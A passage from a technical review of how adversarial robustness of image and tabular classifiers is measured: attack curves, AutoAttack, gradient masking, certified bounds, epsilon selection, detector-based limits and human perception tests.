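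At the usual bound of 8/255, the ordinary classifier had a robust accuracy of 0% and the one with extra training had 1.4%. The extra training roughly doubled the mean L-infinity distance, from 0.0052 to 0.0102, or from about 1.3 to 2.6 grey levels, but nearly every image on both models still failed before the bound of 8. Anyone who expects an attacker to use 8 grey levels can therefore treat both models as defenceless. A developer who wants to know whether a training method helps needs the distances, because the accuracies at that bound barely show the improvement.

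The weakness of a mean distance is that it depends partly on the value assigned to images that no attack breaks. On a third classifier, trained specifically to resist attacks, Siedel and colleagues' attacks all failed on 4% of the images. They assigned those images the largest distance found on any other image. The median does not depend on this choice as long as the attacks break more than half of the images.

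Software can also inflate the distances. In tests of a widely used toolbox, several attacks kept going after the model's answer had changed and used up their whole allowance. *Evaluating the Evaluators* lists inconsistent implementations among the main reasons published attack results are hard to compare, along with differences in models, metrics and computing budgets.

### What AutoAttack combines, and what it leaves out

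Different attacks fail on different models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four of them into AutoAttack, which needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. FAB looks for the smallest change that leads to another class. Square Attack makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if at least one of the four attacks does.

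They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten percentage points. Two CIFAR-10 defences show why the variety matters:

| Attack | Robust accuracy, defence 1 | Robust accuracy, defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 79.3% |
| PGD version, cross-entropy error | 89.5% | 40.0% |
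| PGD version, score-ratio error | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Figure in the original paper | 31.4% | 52.4% |

A tester who used only the cross-entropy version would have judged the first defence excellent. On the second defence, FAB broke no images, and the combined figure is lower than any single attack's because the attacks succeeded on different images.

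Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, and a new defence needs further testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may stop them for reasons that have little to do with robustness, such as a processing step that makes gradients useless. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and targets whatever makes standard attacks fail against it. The adapted attack that lowered MeanSparse's accuracy on RobustBench by about two points was of this kind. For each model, the leaderboard lists the best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

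AutoAttack also gives only one point on the curve per run. To approximate a whole curve, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten bounds for each model. They compared it with their own combination of attacks that search for the smallest change. AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average at the customary L-infinity bounds, on 13 models they had not used for tuning. In L2, their combination lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet model. AutoAttack figures therefore look fairly tight at 8/255 but less so in L2. All the attacks in the combination use gradients, so it could still overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients.

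### A curve that went the wrong way

Research on election equipment provides a particularly clear example of failure. Many American voters fill in bubbles on paper ballots, and a scanner decides whether each bubble contains a mark. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six common types of classifier for this task. They attacked each classifier using 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that it had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They used two forms of one of AutoAttack's PGD versions. One increased cross-entropy, the error that training usually reduces, and the other was based on the difference between the classifier's two raw scores.

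| Model and attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, score difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the cross-entropy attack, VGG-16's robust accuracy rose from 0% at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with epsilon, because any change within 64 grey levels is also within 255, so a change that fools the model at the smaller bound is still allowed at the larger one. A valid curve of attack success therefore never falls as epsilon grows. At 255/255 the bound permits any image, so the attacker could simply replace a blank bubble with a filled one. The 453 images survived because the search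 failed to find adversarial changes that were available.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. For one image, ResNet-20 produced a score of 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "blank". To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The probability of "blank" should have been about 10⁻⁴³, but the computer rounded it to zero, which left probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of cross-entropy depends on the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer, which was also 1 and 0, so the gradient was zero and the attack had no direction to follow. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient. The attack that used the difference between the raw scores avoided this rounding and worked.

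Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that harmful changes exist but the gradients do not lead to them. A defence usually causes it, but these models had none.

Carrying forward every success from smaller bounds would have corrected VGG-16's last figure to 0%, but it would not have fixed ResNet-20's results, because the cross-entropy attack left at least 16.8% at every bound when the true figure was 0% throughout. A curve built from the smallest successful perturbation found for each image carries successes forward automatically, so it can't show the drop in attack success that would warn testers of a problem. Testers should also run a fixed-bound attack separately at several large bounds and look at the raw results.

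The rule applies to a search over every change within the bound, not to a particular series of altered images. When the team printed and scanned blank bubbles, one classifier's accuracy rose from 84.8% on unaltered bubbles to 98.4% on those attacked at 4/255. The attack did not account for printing and scanning.

### Other signs of a failed attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends several other checks:

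| Expected result | Likely problem if it does not hold |
|---|---|
| Success reaches 100% at a large enough epsilon | the attack is too weak, or gradients are hidden |
| Many small steps work better than one large step | gradients are misleading, or the step size is wrong |
| Attacks with gradients beat attacks without them | gradients are hidden |
| Attacks beat random noise of the same size | the search is failing |
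| Doubling the number of steps does not raise success | the search stopped too early |

The paper advises comparing attacks image by image, because two attacks with the same average may succeed on different images. It also warns that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass every check.

*SDM* (2026) has examples of a healthy curve and a suspicious one. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, a PGD-type attack succeeded on 59.6% of images at an L-infinity bound of 4/255, and its success rate rose at each of the next five bounds, reaching 99.5% at 24/255. In L2, the C&W attack levelled off at 89.0% for the two largest bounds. The PGD-type attack succeeded on 99.96% of images at the largest bound, 3.0, so the C&W plateau is not good evidence that the remaining 11% are unusually secure.

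Weak attacks underestimate success rates and also overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a network. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) measured a median L2 distance of 1.15 on the MNIST network from Mądry's group, where C&W gave 3.24. A threshold based on the C&W figure would have been almost three times too large.

With only two classes, a failed attack can resemble a successful one. The checklist suggests that under heavy distortion accuracy should drop to the level of guessing, which is 50% for ballot bubbles. One small ballot classifier stayed at about 50% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack at 16/255 and above, but the score-difference attack reduced it to 0% at 32/255 and above. In a separate test on this network, the gradient was zero at the first step for 498 of 500 marked bubbles, so most marked bubbles were probably still classified correctly because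 the cross-entropy attack had no gradient to follow. Checking whether the attack reached 100% success would have revealed the failure.

Comparing the attack success rates of two models can also mislead, because each rate counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose model A classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 38 of them, while model B classifies 60 correctly and the attack flips 18. The success rate is 40% against A and 30% against B, which makes B look more robust, but A still classifies 57 images correctly under attack and B only 42. Reporting robust accuracy as well, or comparing the models only on images that both classify correctly without the attack, avoids the confusion.

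### Bracketing the true curve

A measured attack curve gives a lower bound on the true success rate, and certificates give an upper bound. Suppose a proof method gives the ten invented images, in order, certified radii of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 2.2, 1.5, 2.4, 3.0, 2.6, 4.0 and 5.0 grey levels. At an epsilon of 2, the attacks have broken one image and the proofs rule out a successful attack on six. The other three are undecided, so the true success rate on these ten is between 10% and 40%. At an epsilon of 8, the attacks have broken seven images and the proofs rule out none, so the true rate is between 70% and 100%.

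Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a verified robust accuracy of 93.32% at a perturbation bound of 0.3 and found that it classified 93.96% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. The lower and upper limits on its robust accuracy are therefore close, as they are for the certified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench.

A wide gap means that the attacks are weak, the proofs are loose, or both. It doesn't show where the true value lies between the two limits, so taking the midpoint would be a guess. Better attacks can show how much of the gap came from weak attacks. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how far successful attacks lay above the certified radius. Their new attack reduced the median perturbation by more than 10% compared with similar methods, so some of the earlier gap came from the attacks. They attacked the certified model itself, because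 the two limits bracket the true value only if they describe the same model.

The upper limit also has to come from a proof. Siedel and colleagues tried CLEVER, a method that estimates a safe radius from random samples around an image. On the classifier trained with random alterations, 54% of its L-infinity estimates exceeded a distance at which an attack had succeeded. The average estimate, 0.0128, was also above the average attack distance of 0.0102. CLEVER did better on the ordinary classifier, but about 15% of its estimates were still too large.

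### When two curves cross

Even accurate curves may not show that one model is more robust than another. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared small CIFAR-10 networks at three L-infinity bounds. One network was trained on attacked images, and another with what they call a robust loss.

| Bound | Robust accuracy, trained on attacked images | Robust accuracy, robust loss |
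|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% |

The network trained on attacked images does better at 1/255 but much worse at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that such reversals can follow any pattern. For any two sets of bounds with no bounds in common, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier does better at every bound in the first set and the other does better at every bound in the second. They also checked 22 robustness papers from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one bound.

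Newer models also change rank as the perturbation bound changes. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at different L2 bounds, 17 moved by at least five places, and all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two in L-infinity. But they found only one pair whose L-infinity curves crossed above the benchmark bound, so most of the reordering in that norm seems to happen at smaller bounds, where accuracy on unaltered images still has a large influence.

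They instead propose ranking models by the area under the whole robustness–perturbation curve. This avoids choosing one epsilon, but it still requires a range. Their range ends once every model has failed on every image, a limit unrelated to what an attacker would do or a person would see. They accept that users should consider where along the curve robustness matters to them.

If one curve lies below the other throughout, the choice is easier and may not need a full evaluation. Further searching can only lower a candidate's robustness curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a candidate if a test that uses little compute already puts its curve below the current model's. This works only if the current model has been tested thoroughly, because a better attack could lower its curve too.

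The shape of a curve can also show that developers trained a model for a particular test. Risse and colleagues examined networks trained to resist L-infinity changes of 0.1 on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images. Both curves changed slope at about 0.1. The researchers interpret this as a possible sign that training had made the networks only just able to withstand changes of that size on many images. A test at exactly 0.1 would count those images as robust, even if a slightly larger change caused the network to misclassify them.

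## Deriving a tolerable distortion from attack results

One can derive an epsilon from an attack curve by choosing a success rate and reading off the corresponding perturbation size, without studying users or attackers. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) automated this in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* because, as far as they knew, researchers had until then picked perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset.

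### Searching for the 10% point

A decision tree classifies a row of data by comparing one feature after another with fixed thresholds, and a random forest combines the answers of many trees. Gerlach and colleagues wrote the attack success rate as

η(ε) = 1 − AdvAcc(ε) / Acc

where Acc is the accuracy on unaltered rows and AdvAcc(ε) is the robust accuracy at an L-infinity bound of ε. They looked for the ε at which η is 0.1, the 10% point of the curve.

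They first trained an ordinary random forest on 80% of the data as a stand-in for the models they would train later. They could not use a robustly trained forest, because its training would have depended on the ε they were trying to find. They guessed a value for ε and checked, for each remaining row, whether any change within ε would alter the forest's prediction. They then computed η, adjusted the guess and repeated the check until η was close to 10%. They adjusted the guess with the Newton–Raphson method, which extrapolates from the slope of the curve, and after a number of steps switched to drawing a straight line between the two best guesses. For example, if 0.02 gave a success rate of 6% and 0.04 gave 14%, the line would give 0.03 as the next guess.

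For a forest, each row can be checked exactly. The forest has a finite number of thresholds, so the check can be written as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Gerlach and colleagues solved these programs with SCIP, an open-source solver. SCIP either finds a successful change within ε or proves that none exists, so the success rate does not depend on the strength of an attack. They also stored the smallest successful change found for each row, so they could skip many rows in later rounds.

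The resulting values range from 0.06 on a set of German loan applications to 0.000152 on a set of card payments, a factor of almost 400. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1, the first is 6% of the range and the second about 0.015%. Within each dataset, a single epsilon still applies to every column, so the problem of unlike features remains. Gerlach and colleagues numbered the categories of each categorical feature in sequence, which they acknowledge puts some categories further apart than others.

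Gerlach and colleagues chose 10% with the attacker in mind. They wanted perturbations that reduce accuracy but are as small as possible, so that they are hard to detect. They argue that detectors would probably flag large perturbations, citing detection rates above 80% on image datasets and up to 98% on tabular ones. They also expected robust training to help most against small perturbations. These reasons support a small epsilon, but they would justify a target of 5% or 20% about as well. Gerlach and colleagues call their choice conservative, and it is in that it avoids overstating what an attacker can do undetected. For a defender, though, a small epsilon is lenient because a model can meet it more easily.

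### Trying the value on another forest

With epsilon fixed, Gerlach and colleagues trained several kinds of tree model and tested them all at that value. One kind was again an ordinary random forest, so their results can show whether the value transfers to new forests. If it does, an attack should make the new forests misclassify about 10% of the rows they otherwise classify correctly. The last column below gives η, calculated from the median accuracies they report.

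| Dataset | Epsilon (mean ± standard deviation) | Accuracy of later forests | Robust accuracy at epsilon | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 73% | 70% | 4% |
| Wine | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 97% | 86% | 11% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 92% | 83% | 10% |
| MS Malware | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 58% | 41% | 29% |
| Adult | 0.0033 ± 0.0009 | 85% | 84% | 1% |
| CIS Fraud | 0.000152 ± 0.000003 | 77% | 10% | 87% |

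Only Wine and Ionosphere are near 10%. Because of rounding, the true figure for Adult could be anywhere from 0% to a little over 2%, but rounding cannot explain the overall spread.

Gerlach and colleagues also tuned the two sets of forests differently, the surrogates for the best possible performance and the later forests for both accuracy and robust accuracy at the chosen epsilon. This may explain the low success rates on Adult and German Credit. It doesn't explain the results on MS Malware and CIS Fraud well, because tuning for robustness should lower the success rate. On MS Malware, the epsilon itself was unstable, with a standard deviation almost as large as its mean. On CIS Fraud, it varied by only about 2% between repetitions, yet the later forests failed on most rows. The attack curve there may be so steep that a slightly different forest fails almost completely at the same epsilon,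 but the published accuracies are not enough to confirm or rule this out.

An experiment with surrogates of different sizes gives another reason to expect poor transfer. On Adult, German Credit and CIS Fraud, deeper trees tended to give a smaller epsilon, while the number of trees had little effect once there were enough of them. Gerlach and colleagues see the result mainly as a way to save time by using fewer trees, since a tenth of the trees made the search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. But developers choose tree depth for accuracy, and on these datasets a deeper surrogate also tends to lower epsilon, which makes the robustness requirement easier to meet.

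### Why a fragile surrogate gives a lax requirement

Suppose two banks screen the same kind of card payment, and the same criminals can alter the same details by the same amounts. Attacks on the first bank's surrogate reach a 10% success rate at an epsilon of 0.01, while attacks on the second bank's surrogate reach it at 0.001. The procedure then requires the second bank's model to withstand only a tenth as much distortion, because its surrogate is more fragile. If the second bank trains a more robust model and repeats the procedure with that as the surrogate, the requirement rises, although neither the criminals nor the payments have changed.

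A model that labels every input "not fraud" has an attack success rate of zero at every epsilon, so the search would never reach 10%. Gerlach and colleagues saw a milder form of this on CIS Fraud, where some models seemed to gain robustness by mostly predicting the more common class.

An attack curve measures how vulnerable one model is. It does not reflect how much harm an error does, so a mislabelled wine counts as much as a missed fraud, or whether a clerk would question the altered figure. Someone who can weigh those consequences has to set the acceptable failure rate. Even then, a rate of 10% averaged over all payments may understate the danger, because a criminal who can identify the vulnerable tenth in advance will use only those.

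Some attack success curves do not yield an epsilon. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested medical image classifiers at bounds from 2/255 to 32/255. White-box attacks succeeded 93.1% to 94.1% of the time on one family of networks and at least 99.5% on another. The paper interprets this as evidence that attack success is decoupled from perturbation size. A simpler explanation is that most images had already failed at 2/255 or below, in which case the epsilon for a 10% attack success target would lie below the tested range.

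The procedure is still useful for comparing training methods, because a comparison needs a test that some models pass and others fail. On CIS Fraud, attacks at the chosen epsilon reduced the accuracy of ordinary boosted trees from 76% to 3%, while a robust boosting method stayed at 78%. A much smaller epsilon might not have separated them. On Adult, however, none of the six methods that finished training lost more than one percentage point of accuracy, so the chosen epsilon was too small even for this purpose.

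A developer can also compare the distortion at which the model's failure rate reaches 10% with a limit obtained elsewhere. If a bank finds that customers can misstate an amount by 2% of its range without anyone noticing, and its model's failure rate reaches 10% at a distortion of 0.015%, the model is not ready.

### Keeping 95% of an attack's success

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, also work back from success to size, but their target is a share of what an existing attack achieves. For CIFAR-10 they set the L1 bound at 4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1,020 grey levels in total. An attacker could spend that by moving four colour values from one end of the scale to the other, or by moving 1,020 values by one level each. Shirian and colleagues kept the total fixed and added a cap c on the change to any single value, which they tightened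 in steps down to 2 grey levels. For each cap they calculated

retention(c) = success rate with cap c / success rate without a cap

and selected the tightest cap with a retention of at least 95%.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one attack succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16 grey levels. The capped attack therefore retained 96.5% of the uncapped success rate, and 16 was the tightest cap that qualified. Across 18 combinations of dataset, ordinary model and attack, the selected caps ranged from 2 to 32 grey levels. These attacks could therefore succeed nearly as often without most of their largest changes, provided they searched within the cap from the start. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped finished perturbations to 16 grey levels, one attack's success rate was 3.8%, compared with 91.9% for a search that stayed within the cap throughout.

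The selected cap depends on the attack as well as the model. On one robustly trained ImageNet network, the first attack met the 95% rule only without a cap, while the second kept its full success rate with a cap of 4 grey levels. Retention can also be high when an attack rarely succeeds. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, a cap of 32 retained 96.5% of the uncapped success rate, which was only 8.65%.

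A weak reference attack can also make the rule accept a cap that a stronger reference would rule out. On another ImageNet network, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32 and 67.25% with a cap of 4. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search had missed some successful perturbations. The cap of 4 qualifies when compared with the uncapped success rate, of which it retains 106%, but not when compared with the best rate, 78.75%, of which it retains 85%.

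Shirian and colleagues conclude that no universal cap exists, and they do not claim that people would overlook the capped perturbations. Their caps show how small the largest change can be before an attack loses much of its success. A defender can infer from this that a filter that catches only large changes to single pixels would miss many of these attacks, but cannot infer how much distortion to tolerate.

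### Averaging accuracy up to a visible limit

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, avoid choosing a single epsilon by averaging robust accuracy over a range:

area score = (1/ε_max) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

Each image's contribution to the score is its minimal adversarial distance, capped at ε_max and then divided by ε_max. For the ten invented photographs used earlier, the score is 42% when ε_max is 16 and 24% when it is 30.

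Bouniot and colleagues used those two limits for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated the noticing threshold, beyond which a perturbation becomes visible, at 16 grey levels, and the recognition threshold, beyond which a person would no longer recognise the class, at 30. They illustrated both with example images but reported no test with observers. Participants in the study by Sen and colleagues noticed noise at 4 grey levels, though on a much larger picture.

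The limit can change which model scores higher. Bouniot and colleagues used the method of Mądry and colleagues to train one CIFAR-10 network on attacks of up to 4 grey levels and another on attacks of up to 8. With a limit of 16, the first scored 52.6% and the second 52.1%. With a limit of 30, the first scored 34.9% and the second 36.1%.

Averaging robust accuracy over perturbation sizes can also hide a complete failure at some sizes. Averaged from 0 to 16 grey levels, a model with 60% robust accuracy up to 8 and none beyond scores 30%, the same as a model with 30% throughout. But an attacker who uses 12 grey levels can make the first model misclassify every image, while the second keeps its 30% accuracy.

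The area-based ranking that Scionis and colleagues propose needs no visible limit. Their index divides each model's area by the area for a hypothetical best model, which is assigned the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved on each image. The area under a complete curve equals the mean minimal adversarial distance, so the index ranks models by mean distance. Adding a stronger model to the pool lowers the other models' scores but doesn't change their order. A few images with very large distances can determine that order, even if people could no longer recognise the pictures at those distances.

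### Limits based on automatic detectors

Gerlach and colleagues pointed to detectors to justify a small epsilon, and some researchers make the same argument about images. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) call AutoAttack at 8/255 unrealistically strong because even a simple detector can spot the images it produces. Their detector measures the strength of different spatial frequencies in an image and passes these measurements to a standard classifier, such as a random forest. They calculate the success rate after detection by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks the detector misses.

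The table shows their results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The last column assumes equal numbers of clean and attacked images and is calculated from their reported F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms.

| AutoAttack bound | Attack success | Attacks missed | Success after detection | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 16% |
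| 2/255 | 94.4% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 28% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 26.3% | 14.9% | 38% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 41.3% | 9.6% | 53% |

Of these five sizes, 1/255 would suit an attacker best. That does not make 8/255 too large a requirement, because a bound of 8/255 includes every smaller perturbation. A model that withstands it also withstands the changes at 1/255 that the detector often misses. AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection. Lorenz and colleagues also tested DeepFool and C&W, which search for small perturbations. Both fooled the network on every image, and the same detector missed 53% and 43% of their images, respectively, close to the rate expected from guessing.

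The detector also worked better at higher resolution. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it missed 11% of AutoAttack's images on a 32 × 32 version of ImageNet and 0.7% on a 128 × 128 version, so a perturbation limit based on the detector would have to change with image size.

The argument has nevertheless influenced how researchers test models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, cites it as one reason for not using AutoAttack as its main test. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses 4/255 as its main bound, following earlier work on detection. It supports this choice by reporting that a recent detector averaged 0.94 at 8/255 and 16/255, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but scored notably lower at 4/255.

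The limit depends on which detector is used. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) ran eight detectors on the same AutoAttack images at 3/255, with a target of no more than 0.1% false alarms. The worst caught 0.26% of the successful attacks and the best, their own, caught all of them. Detection rates also depended on the attack. One detector caught 99.6% of AutoAttack's images but only 59.1% of those from a version of PGD with a different loss function. All these attacks targeted only the classifier, so the rates may be much lower against an attacker who also tries to evade the detector.

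*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to distrust very high detection rates. It proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search can always succeed because the original is within that distance. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector should have rejected it if its label were wrong.

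The search is far too slow for practical use, but it can be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Some of those claims were therefore probably too optimistic, and a limit based on them would be too low.

A detector with a proven guarantee avoids this doubt, but someone has to choose epsilon first. The detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) refuses inputs on which the classifier's top score is only slightly ahead of the next. If there is a known limit on how fast the scores can change, a small perturbation cannot move an image far past the boundary between two classes, so the detector catches every successful attack within the chosen L2 bound. With a larger bound,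 it must also refuse more clean images. On a CIFAR-10 network with a known limit, it refused 10.5% of clean images at a bound of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at the customary 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. An operator who can review only a tenth of clean images could therefore cover perturbations up to roughly 0.1, even if attackers could make much larger ones.

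## Testing when people notice a change

An automatic detector may catch changes that nobody would see and miss obvious ones, so researchers have to find a noticing threshold by showing altered inputs to people and recording their answers. Recent experiments seem to disagree. At an L-infinity bound of 8/255, people spotted anywhere from 27% to over 80% of altered images, depending on the experiment. The experiments used different images, attacks and questions, and a detection rate means little without knowing which answers participants could give and how often they wrongly reported a change.

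### Choosing the question

Researchers can show people one image at a time or a pair to compare. The usual designs give different results when a change is invisible:

| Test | What the observer sees | Result if the change is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Single image | one image, altered or not | equal flag rates for altered and unaltered images |
| Two-way forced choice | the original and the altered version, unlabelled | 50% correct |
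| Same or different | a pair, sometimes identical | "different" equally often for altered and identical pairs |

A single-image test suits cases where the person checking never sees the original, such as a moderator reviewing uploaded photographs. Its weakness is that some people call an image altered much more readily than others. A forced choice removes most of that difference, because everyone has to pick one of two images even when they see no difference between them. The researcher has to randomise which side shows the altered image, since people who guess may favour one side.

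Same-or-different tests need identical pairs as controls, because without them someone who always answered "different" would get a perfect score. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) gave 35 listeners 30 pairs of speech recordings, of which 21 contained an original and an altered version and nine were identical.

The meaning of a detection score depends on which answers participants can choose. *IAP* (2025) tested attacks that alter only one patch of an image on 28 people with a background in machine learning. Each saw 20 pairs of images and could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither were adversarial. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs for the paper's own attack and 94.5% for the attack it was compared with. If participants had been forced to pick a side and had guessed whenever they saw no change,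 the 4.2% would have been about 52%.

A rating scale can separate changes that people see from changes that bother them. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), 18 people compared altered images with their originals and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). But people who know that an image is altered may report a difference because they expect one, so a rating test also needs pairs of identical images.

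### Unaltered images and d-prime

People who are looking for altered images will flag some unaltered ones. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, separates how well people can tell the two kinds apart from how readily they say "altered". In the model, each image gives the viewer an impression of tampering, which varies in strength from trial to trial. These strengths follow a bell curve, with the same spread for both kinds of image but a higher average for altered ones. The viewer says "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off.

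D-prime, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The hit rate H is the share of altered images that people flag, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of unaltered images they flag. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If people flag both kinds of image equally often, d′ is 0.

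The share of altered images that people flag doesn't show how well they notice the change unless they are also tested on unaltered images. Suppose they flag 42% of the altered images. If they also flag 40% of the unaltered ones, d′ is −0.20 + 0.25 = 0.05, and they can barely tell the difference. If they flag only 5% of the unaltered ones, d′ is −0.20 + 1.64 = 1.44, and they can tell fairly well.

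The 42% figure comes from an experiment by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, they attacked commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They then showed people 50 images in random order, 25 of them altered, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". The rates below are averages over ten groups of participants, and the d′ values are calculated from those averages.

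| L-infinity bound | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |

Zhao and colleagues stress that 58% of the altered images at 16/255 passed the human check. But the participants were very cautious about flagging images, and flagged only 2% of the unaltered ones. Under the model, if they had flagged images more readily, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would have caught about 84% of the altered images at 16/255 and 52% at 8/255. An operator who can re-examine a fifth of harmless images might therefore catch twice as many attacks as the published rate suggests.

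That projection relies on the model's assumption of equal spreads and on group averages. Averaging over people with different cut-offs usually makes d′ somewhat too small. d′ also can't be calculated when nobody flags an unaltered image, because z(0) is minus infinity. Analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the number shown, so 0 out of 25 becomes 0.5/26, or 1.9%.

Researchers can also use d′ to compare single-image tests with forced-choice tests. In a two-way forced choice, the expected share of correct answers under the model is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. A d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct, close to the 75% that researchers often use as the threshold in such tests.

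### Viewing conditions and participants

A perturbation of fixed size may be plain on a large monitor and invisible on a phone. What matters is how large the image appears to the eye, which vision researchers state as an angle:

visual angle = 2 · arctan(image width / (2 × viewing distance))

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes its viewing conditions in enough detail for another laboratory to reproduce them. Participants sat 61 cm from the screen in a dimmed room and saw images 15.24 cm wide, a visual angle of 14.2°, for about 63 milliseconds. They were asked to classify each picture, so the results don't show how large a change must be before people notice it. The set-up does show why resolution matters. At that angle, a picture 224 pixels wide has about 16 pixels per degree, while a CIFAR-10 picture stretched to the same width has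 only about two, so each of its pixels is visible as a block.

Researchers who run tests online can control how images are displayed, but not the viewing distance. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) enlarges every picture to 256 × 256 by repeating pixels, so that smoothing does not blur the perturbation. It mixes unaltered images with altered ones and shows each participant at most one altered version of any picture, which stops people from comparing versions from memory. Image files also need to be stored losslessly, because ordinary JPEG compression can erase or disguise changes of a few grey levels.

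*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-minute online test of whether people notice attacks that aren't limited by a pixel norm, such as recolouring a wall. Participants must first read five colour-vision plates correctly, because including colour-blind people would make recolouring seem harder to notice than it is. They must also show that they understand the task, and later checks catch those who stop paying attention. The recruitment text avoids hinting at what to look for.

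Their protocol also deals with a common mistake in claims of invisibility. If a small study finds no statistically significant difference between altered and unaltered images, the difference may still be large, because the study may have had too few answers to detect it. Fazlija and colleagues instead set a tolerance Δ in advance and call an attack imperceptible only if

|average rating of altered images − average rating of unaltered images| ≤ Δ

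where the rating expresses how modified an image looks and Δ is 0.2. To establish this, the data must rule out differences larger than Δ in either direction. Across 346 participants, all six attacks that they tested failed. Three of these changed colours and three used image generators.

### Fitting a detection curve

A threshold needs answers at several perturbation sizes, including some that people almost never notice and some that they almost always do. Sen and colleagues let participants adjust the strength themselves, but most experimenters fix the sizes and fit a curve to the answers:

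P(ε) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · (1 − exp(−(ε/a)^b))

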